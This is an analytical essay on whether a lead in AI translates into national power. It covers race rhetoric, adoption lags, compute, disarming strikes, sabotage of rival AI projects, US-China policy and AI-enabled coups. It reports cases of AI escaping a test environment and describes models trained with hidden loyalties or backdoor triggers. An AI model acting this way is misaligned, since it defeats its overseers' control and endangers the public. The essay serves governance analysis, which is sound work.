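*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the "no" answers for civil administration. It argues that a state that relies on people for regulation and economic development, as well as defence, could lose ground to one that hands more of this work to AI. Faster passport processing wouldn't worry a rival state, but a government that approved power stations and data centres in two months instead of two years would eventually have more electricity and computing power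 for other uses, including its armed forces.

Governments also have reasons to automate that don't involve rival states. AI administrators would be cheaper and faster, and they wouldn't take bribes or build their own power bases, if the government could control them. Governments have historically invested in schools and extended rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and loyal soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government that needed fewer people would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some oil-rich states.

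This argument changes the table's answer on administration the most. Better administration could harm a rival slowly and indirectly. But a state that automated its permits two years late would still get most of the benefit, and could do so with an older model. The evidence that AI makes ministries more productive is also weak so far. When the American official Rudolf Rojas called keeping a human in the loop untenable, he blamed a lack of staff, not China. Cost therefore seems a stronger motive than rivalry in ordinary government offices, at least for now.

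Leaders who believe that a rival is gaining an advantage by automating its ministries will still feel pressure to do the same, whether or not the automation works. What Kulveit and colleagues fear would then happen because states copied each other, without much evidence of a military or economic benefit.

### Whether the race is real

Some critics think much of the talk of a race serves the people who promote the idea. AI companies want lighter regulation, access to data and government contracts, and agencies want larger budgets. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". The argument may have been sincere, but it also supported the position of OpenAI, which several publishers and authors were suing over copyright. In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó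 hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety and make it harder to cooperate.

The "missile gap" shows how wrong such talk can be. In the late 1950s, US Air Force analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger. By September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers.

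The race was based on a false estimate, yet the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and the Soviet Union built up its own force. Mueller argues that whether states attack or hold back likewise depends on what their leaders believe about AI, even if they are mistaken. Self-interest also can't explain everything governments do. American limits on chip sales to China have cost some American companies billions of dollars, so it is hard to see them only as a favour to industry.

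The objection is strongest where most of the answers in the table are "no". An official who warns that the country will lose the race unless a benefits office buys the newest model should have to explain what a rival would gain from the delay. The warning deserves more weight in cyber operations, because a public laboratory has measured the difference between models. Still, a company that sells the model has an interest in how that result is presented.

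## How a lead in AI would become national power

A state with the world's best AI model gains power over its rivals only when it uses the model to do something they can't match. Suppose one state in a border dispute wants to use a better cyber model to make the other back down. It needs enough inference compute to search thousands of programs for flaws, and a cyber agency whose staff already use the model. The agency then has to get into the rival's power grid and stay there, and the threat of blackouts has to persuade the rival to back down.

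| Link in the chain | How long it may take | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| A better model | The lead may be short: on cyber tasks, open-weight models have followed closed ones by four to seven months | The rival steals the model, or secretly has one as good |
| Enough inference compute | Days if the chips are ready, years if the state has to build data centres | Private firms are using the chips, or electricity runs short |
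| Adoption by agencies | Weeks for a small team, many years for a whole government | Contract disputes, scattered data, untrained staff |
| A capability the rival lacks | Hours for some break-ins, years for a new weapon | The rival copies it, repairs the flaw or finds a countermeasure |
| An effect on what the rival does | Hours in a crisis, or never | The rival doesn't know about the capability, doesn't believe in it or can retaliate |

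The last step can fail even when all the others succeed. If a state reveals that it can switch off a rival's grid, the rival will start looking for the intruder. But the rival has no new reason to back down unless it knows about the access.

### A lead of months and a delay of months

Let G be the number of months between one state getting a model and its rival getting one as good. If the leader takes a months to put the model to work and the rival takes b, then

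head start = G + b − a

If a state has a six-month lead in models and both sides take seven months to put them to use, its head start is six months. If it cuts its own delay to one month, its head start doubles to 12 months, the same gain as doubling its lead in models. The Pentagon waited nearly seven months for ChatGPT, about as long as the longest recent lag between closed and open-weight models.

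A state doesn't always need millions of trained users to benefit from a lead in AI. Thirty specialists with a powerful model could search a rival's networks, so a cyber agency may be able to use a new model within weeks. A logistics command would take longer, because it has to connect its databases and retrain its staff before the same model helps it move supplies faster.

### Two measures of computing power

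A state also needs computing power that it can use in time. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring National Inference Compute, which is how fast a country can produce model output of a given quality, and Compute Mobilization Latency, which is how long its government needs to redirect that capacity in an emergency. Fixing the quality matters because a weak model can produce huge amounts of useless text.

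If R is the daily output of the mobilised capacity and M the latency in days, then the total output t days into a crisis is

output = R × (t − M)

once t is larger than M. Suppose one country can produce 100 units a day after 60 days of preparation, and its rival can produce 30 units a day after five. The first country's total doesn't pass its rival's until day 84. In a crisis that lasts two months, its larger stock of chips contributes nothing.

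Even in a long competition, nobody knows how much more power a country would gain from more computing. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing resources would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and leave the question open. They add that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

### How a small lead could grow

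These delays would matter less if the leader pulled further ahead every month. Some writers expect this to happen once AI does most AI research, and believe it could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as technological and other advantages large enough for their owner "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis).

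Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case that a lead in AI would become national power in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that if AI rapidly improves itself, a country only months ahead could have far more capable systems while its rivals' systems are still at roughly human level. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could then do decades of military research in a few years. The leading country could use the resulting weapons to disarm its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons.

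Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

A simple model shows how fast research would have to become for a short lead to grow that large. Suppose each state's research speeds up k-fold once its AI reaches a certain level, and the follower reaches that level L months after the leader. By then, the leader is ahead by

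gap = k × L

months of progress at the old pace. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead becomes a gap of about 11 months. A tenfold speed-up would make it five years. To reach the 20-year gap of the Gulf War, research would have to become 40 times faster.

The follower then speeds up too. If it has similar computing power and nobody interferes, it gets each new weapon design six months after the leader does. The leader therefore has about six months to build and use its weapons, but factories and test ranges rarely work that fast.

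*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a stronger version of the argument. Its supporters expect the gap to keep growing because the leader's AI would also help overcome shortages of chips and energy. A follower with fewer chips could then fall further behind in time as well as in capability.

The evidence so far supports some acceleration but nothing close to tenfold. METR's estimate covers only one company, and OpenAI's agents still complete fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Those copies would still have to share the chips for their experiments.

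Theft could also erase the lead. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal American companies' algorithms or model weights unless the companies improve their security. A rival that stole the latest weights could begin its own rapid research almost immediately.

### If AI spreads like electricity

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that adoption decides which country gains most from a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use. He thinks such technologies change the balance of power as they spread through an economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread new machine tools more widely through its industry and became the stronger economic power.

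Electricity shows why adoption can take so long. Pruet and colleagues point out that factories first used electricity as a direct substitute for centralised mechanical power. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

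Michael Horowitz developed a similar theory for armed forces, called adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It predicts how an innovation will spread based on its financial cost and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make carriers their main striking force.

Open-weight models make AI cheaper, but they don't make armed forces easier to reorganise. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". An army that reorganised early could keep its advantage for years after its rivals had equally good models.

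These theories may underestimate AI because earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. An AI agent might connect old databases or write training material, which would shorten the delay in adoption. Some military technologies also matter before they spread. The United States had only a few atomic bombs in 1945, but they changed its position in the world without changing how its factories worked. Ding's theory is therefore a better guide to economic strength over decades than to a cyberattack next year.

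### What a disarming strike would need

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War doesn't show that a state with a technological lead can defeat a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Only a "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear and give the state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

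To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to counter the rival's submarines, bombers, missile silos and mobile launchers. It could try to destroy the weapons, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Submarines are especially hard to destroy because an attacker has to find all of them at about the same time and track them until its weapons arrive. AI could pick out faint signals by combining data from many sensors. But LawAI, a research organisation, points out that physics limits how much useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. A navy could also use decoys or keep its submarines in waters that its own ships protect.

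Mobile launchers are easier to see but can leave before a missile arrives. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by then. The attacker would have to track the launcher while the missile is in flight or have weapons nearby. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons could together threaten mobile nuclear forces. An attacker might then strike those forces without being the first to use nuclear weapons, which could make the decision to attack easier.

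LawAI notes that American nuclear weapons aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly, but an attacker might hack the command systems that transmit launch orders. Nuclear powers have prepared for losing their leaders, so an attacker could cut every line of communication and still face a nuclear response. British missile submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to make retaliation possible after its leaders had died.

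Even very reliable weapons might not be good enough. If the attacker has a chance q of destroying each of N targets, its chance of destroying them all is

chance = q^N

The table applies this to an imaginary rival with 95 mobile launchers and five submarines.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
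| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The formula assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a new sensor could expose all five submarines at once, or a good decoy could save them all. Missile defence would help the attacker. If the attacker destroyed each target with 95% reliability, each surviving target fired one missile, and the attacker's defences stopped 90% of those missiles, the attacker would have a 61% chance of escaping any nuclear hit. But submarines carry far more than one missile. An American Ohio-class submarine carries 20, each with room for several warheads.

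Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome these obstacles. He imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Most of the other analysts are more doubtful. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that a rival could thwart such a strike with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

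In the 2025 interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, say AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They warn that it could still cause arms races and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but suggests that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

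A lead of a few months is very unlikely to be enough for a successful strike, because the attacker would need several new technologies in large numbers and couldn't rehearse the whole strike. Success is harder to rule out with a lead equivalent to decades of research. The theoretical paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes, rather than shows, that whoever first builds human-level general AI and keeps control of it will dominate its rival completely. Its conclusion that deterrence fails follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that a lead in AI would bring such dominance.

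A rival that fears losing its nuclear weapons can become more dangerous even if it never loses them. It may build more launchers, or it may prepare to fire as soon as its radar shows an attack, which could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to disable it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage will deter states from seeking a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation.

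Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the developer's messages, devices and buildings. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or weights, so that the finished model performed badly. After that would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes and finally a wider war. The authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by burying it, because an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

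To keep the standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear to everyone. They also want inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

A major difficulty is that rivals have to be able to see the project and reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that the project's security would have to keep out terrorists while letting in rival governments. Rivals can probably find projects that need many thousands of advanced chips, but future methods may need fewer chips. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

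A covert attack may also give its victim no reason to stop the project. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may blame a software bug and not realize it was attacked.

A state may also struggle to know when to act. If AI speeds up research gradually, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, no single event marks the start of a bid for domination. A state that attacks early may hit an ordinary commercial project, while one that waits may find copies of the model already running elsewhere. Even successful sabotage may only delay a rival. Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

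Sabotage is more believable as a way to delay an AI project than as a lasting deterrent. The threat of it could still reduce the value of a lead, since a state that expects sabotage has to spend money on guards, backups and secrecy that it could have spent on research.

### How a national project could fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways an American national project to build superintelligence could fail. They consider any one of them enough to stop the project from achieving its goals.

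| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The lead is too small | China overtakes the United States in AI |
| Dangerous capabilities spread | Terrorists use AI to make biological weapons |
| War | A rival attacks because it fears the project |
| Technical limits | Better models need more computing power than the United States has |
| Misalignment | The developers lose control of their AI |
| No decisive advantage | Rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons |
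| Governance failure | Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government can't agree to use it |

Suppose, for illustration, that the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures. If the risks were independent, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. But the risks are connected, since a larger lead could leave more time for safety but frighten a rival into attacking.

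Technical limits could give rivals years to respond. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model in which AI doubles world productivity within three years if human-level general AI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 2,500-fold increase would take just over five years.

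Misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, can keep a lead in AI from becoming national power. Even a state with the best model, plenty of computing power and full adoption could fail to control what its AI does. A misaligned system could also harm countries that never competed to develop AI.

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. Present evidence is much too weak to establish that. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, which showed that developers can fail to contain current systems, but not that such systems could take control of a country.

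States may accept this risk because they fear losing to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower. In their model of an AI race, Roussel and colleagues assumed a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is 50,000 times Compton's limit.

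### When the runner-up could do better

Less extreme accidents could also reduce the value of being first. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's long-term gain depends on AI's benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. It builds on Ding's comparison of AI development to a sprint and adoption to a marathon. A country that loses the sprint could win the marathon if it handles AI failures better, partly by learning from the sprint winner's mistakes.

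In Jackson's notional example, the runner-up's costs are 5% lower than the winner's. He gives no amounts, but suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and costs the winner 95 and the runner-up 90.25. The winner then gains 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75. If the runner-up starts a year late, its total gain overtakes the winner's about two years after the winner started.

This result depends on costs that nearly cancel the benefits. If the winner's costs are only 20, it gains 80 a year and the runner-up gains 81, so the runner-up takes 81 years to make up for a one-year delay. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AI accidents become frequent and expensive. It also assumes that the winner doesn't use its head start to stop the runner-up from catching up.

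Resilience would also help the state that leads in AI. A power company that can restore electricity by hand after its own AI agent fails would recover sooner from a rival's cyberattack, so the rival would gain less by threatening blackouts in a border dispute.

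## What a government would do with a lead

Governments have said much more about getting ahead in AI than about what they would do with a lead. In his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump called for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The phrase leaves open how large the advantage should be and whether the United States would use it to deter China, bargain with it or disarm it. The White House came a little closer to naming a purpose in its 2025 AI plan, where it predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

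Chinese official texts are just as general. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called for China to build a first-mover advantage in AI. More recent statements emphasise cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman described talks with Washington as a path to "AI for good and for all" and called for the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that bind the country ahead, so these statements don't show what China would do if it overtook the United States.

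Vague aims let officials agree to seek a lead even when they disagree about its purpose. But vague aims also give a rival no reason to expect restraint. A government with a lead would have at least seven options and could combine several of them.

| Use of the lead | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Preserve it by denying rivals chips and models | Control over suppliers, and enforcement abroad |
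| Build military superiority to deter attacks | Equipment, trained forces and a rival that knows about them |
| Coerce or disarm rivals | A threat that rivals believe and can't answer |
| Trade it for an agreement | Something the rival wants, and a way to check that both sides comply |
| Slow down to make AI safer | A lead at least as long as the delay, or a rival that slows down too |
| Share access with allies | Partners that can protect chips and models from theft |
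| Leave it unused | Confidence that waiting is safe |

### Denying chips and models to rivals

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Trump loosened the limits in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A year later, the H200 was still the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few while China built up its own chip industry (AsiaOne: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

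Chinese companies have also rented advanced American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that sending these chips to any of five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, would require a licence. The rule took effect three days later and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested the same week he might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. If that became policy, the United States would keep China a few years behind in hardware instead of cutting it off.

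Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for stricter limits on China's access to American chips and models by describing two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, Washington stops chip smuggling, overseas chip rental and distillation (training a model on large numbers of another model's answers). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China gets the abilities of a 2028 American model only in 2029 or 2030. The United States and its allies use the time to secure their networks and set rules for AI, and they have more leverage over Beijing. In the other future, Washington does not stop these practices, and China stays only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by adopting AI faster and selling cheap systems around the world.

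METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has lately been doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, a model two years behind the leader could manage tasks only about a hundredth as long.

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. But it also describes ways around the export controls. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia.

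Denial could also backfire. Barnett and Scher say it could antagonise China, alienate allies and encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips or find more efficient methods. Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will catch up, but it competes with Chinese developers. It also does not describe a future in which strict controls work but provoke retaliation, or one in which the American government misuses its lead.

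### Deterring or coercing rivals

A government could use the time to build stronger armed forces. In the future that Anthropic prefers, an overwhelming American lead deters aggression. Deterrence requires a rival to know enough about the new capabilities to fear them but not enough to counter them. Both conditions are easier to meet with a fleet of drones than with hidden access to a power grid. The rival also has to believe that it will be safe if it doesn't attack, because a state that expects its enemy to disarm it anyway has much less to lose by striking first.

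Coercion goes further, because the leader demands that a rival give something up, such as its own frontier AI programme. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed combining a threat with an offer. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Under this plan, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

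A rival would have good reason to refuse a demand to give up its AI programme. Without the programme, it would lose the means to resist further demands, and it would have only the leading state's promise not to make any. Disarming a nuclear rival by force would be far more dangerous, since a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities.

### Trading the lead for an agreement

A government with a lead could instead offer to limit its own AI, or to sell its rival better chips, if the rival accepted limits too. The United States and China have begun to talk but have not made such a trade. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

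Bessent wants the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The planned US-China channel for AI incident warnings needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Both governments would first have to make AI companies report such incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. Each might also worry that a report would reveal its capabilities or weaknesses.

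On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The official Chinese account is less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

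In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment would cover far more, but it is unclear what counts as a major action or as human involvement. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. An American official could say this keeps a human involved, and a Chinese official could disagree. Neither country could easily check what happens inside the other's headquarters.

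Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as current relations allow. VOA quoted him telling a panel that the United States has an advantage, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Any deal is hard to time, because a leader that expects to stay ahead sees little reason to make concessions, and by the time its lead has almost gone, it has little left to offer.

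Barnett and Scher want a much larger agreement, in which countries jointly build the means to monitor frontier AI and stop its development. In their judgment, a halt carries a low risk of war, misuse or loss of control, while an American national project carries a low risk of misuse but a high risk of war and loss of control. These ratings depend on their belief that superintelligence is likely to escape human control. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to enforce and would delay AI's benefits.

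### Using the lead to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down for "an extra year or two". A leader that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead. If it is L months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction f of its rival's, then

months until the rival catches up = L / (1 − f)

A leader with a six-month lead gains six extra months for safety work whether it slows to half speed or stops completely. If it works at half speed, its rival catches up after a year, during which the leader makes six months' worth of progress. If it stops, its rival catches up after six months. To gain an extra year or two, it would need a lead that long, as in the future Anthropic prefers, or a rival that slowed down too.

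The calculation assumes that the rival keeps its old pace. A rival that relies on distillation might slow down because it would have fewer new models to copy. The leader might also misjudge the size of its lead, because rivals can hide their best models.

Amodei's call for a slowdown is compatible with his company's support for export controls, since the controls could give the United States time to slow down. But Chinese leaders may find it hard to believe that the United States would weaken China first and then slow down to make AI safer. They have no guarantee that a later president would agree to a slowdown.

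### Sharing with allies or holding back

In its July 2025 plan, the White House also set out to export packages of American chips, models and software to allies. This would bring in money and make other countries less likely to buy Chinese systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that democracies spread data centres and chip production among themselves to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

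The two kinds of sharing can conflict. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies from the new licences, so an American firm could put chips in a Malaysian data centre without applying for one, but a Malaysian firm could not. Malaysia would get access to the computing power but little control over it. More independent access would protect allies better from American pressure, but it would also give thieves more places to steal from.

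A government might also leave its lead unused, by choice or because it can't agree on what to do. Barnett and Scher suggest that officials might decline to use superintelligence for fear of an abuse of power, or find that the public won't accept measures invasive enough to stop others from building it. Waiting avoids a dangerous mistake, but a government with a short lead can lose it in the meantime.

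### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials tried or considered most of these options. They first tried to preserve the monopoly. In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952.

In June 1946, the United States also offered to give up its bombs, but only once an international authority was controlling dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, inspectors could visit any country and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan failed after the Soviet Union insisted on banning the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while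 the Americans kept their bombs, and even after those bombs were gone, American scientists would still have known how to build more.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* that interest in preventive war was surprisingly widespread among American officers and officials in the early nuclear age. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950.

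The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. According to the historian David Rosenberg, each bomb took 39 men more than two days to assemble. In May 1949, a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack could kill 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender or preventing its army from advancing into Western Europe. A country with the best AI model but too little inference compute would have a similar problem, because it could show that something was possible but couldn't do it on the necessary scale.

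In June 1948, the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb. Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. Planes of that type had bombed Hiroshima, but these weren't equipped to carry atomic weapons. The blockade continued until May 1949, by which time American and British aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year. The bombers may have discouraged attacks on those aircraft, but they did not end the blockade.

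The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. American intelligence had thought this would most likely happen in mid-1953. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he concludes that American nuclear weapons probably made Stalin more cautious about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

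*Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, finds a similar pattern over a longer period. It covers 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another change its behaviour or give something up. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 32% for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons can deter attacks, but that nuclear threats made for smaller gains are hard to believe. The raw percentages could mislead if nuclear states made more difficult demands. Matthew Kroenig disputes the conclusion. In his data on 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises, the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win.

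AI could be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons have been. A threat to turn off a city's power for an hour is easier to believe than a threat to destroy the city. But a blackout does less harm, so a determined government may endure it.

### Where the comparison fails

| | Atomic bombs, 1945 to 1949 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | An American aircraft detected debris from the first Soviet test within a week | A company can use its best model internally without telling anyone |
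| Duration | Four years | Four to seven months over open-weight models on cyber tasks in 2026 |
| Ownership | The American government owned the bombs and the plants that made their cores | Private companies own most of the leading models |

American officials took about ten months after Hiroshima to prepare the plan that Baruch presented, so a nuclear monopoly of only seven months would have ended before he presented it. A government with a lead in AI would therefore need to decide beforehand what it wanted from an agreement.

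Secrecy could leave even the leading country's own government uninformed. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially for AI research, and some of these systems may never reach the public. They worry that a company could gain great power this way before the rest of society noticed. A president might not know how large the country's lead was, or might hear about it only from the executives who controlled the systems.

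Private ownership matters because executives, generals and presidents may want different things from a lead. A company might want to sell its model worldwide when the government wants to keep it secret. NSPM-11 is meant to stop suppliers from switching off systems the military depends on, which gives elected leaders more control. But if those leaders wanted to misuse a system, its supplier could do less to stop them.

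### How a small group could seize power

Even dictators need other people to fight, run ministries and keep the economy going. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check on power by replacing the people who might refuse. A small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power in an established democracy.

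Suppose a coup needs 100 accomplices, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and warning others. The chance that nobody does is 0.6%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plotters need just five accomplices, that chance rises to 77%. Forethought describes three ways AI could replace human accomplices.

The most direct method is to make government or military AI openly loyal to one leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that armed robots follow presidential orders. The robots might obey even illegal orders if their developers hadn't settled how they should respond to them. War or a race with another country could make officials deploy the robots before anyone had solved this problem.

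AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI researchers to train the next model to secretly serve him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If the armed forces later bought systems built with these models, he could take control of those systems. Researchers have already trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Forethought acknowledges that putting a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing would currently be very difficult, but expects this to become easier as AI takes over more of the research.

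A few people might also have sole access to the most powerful AI. They could use it to hack military robots, design and build an army of drones, or plan a political campaign to weaken courts and elections. They might not need to control the whole military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight.

| Danger | Safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|
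| Military AI obeys one person | Train it to follow the law, and divide control so that nobody can command enough of it for a coup |
| AI has a hidden loyalty | Let independent auditors examine the model and its training data, and use several AI developers for military systems |
| A few people have the best AI | Share access with other staff, auditors and legislators, and record how people inside the company use it |

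Stix and colleagues suggest similar controls inside companies, including different levels of access for different staff and a board to oversee internal use. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what their unreleased systems can do.

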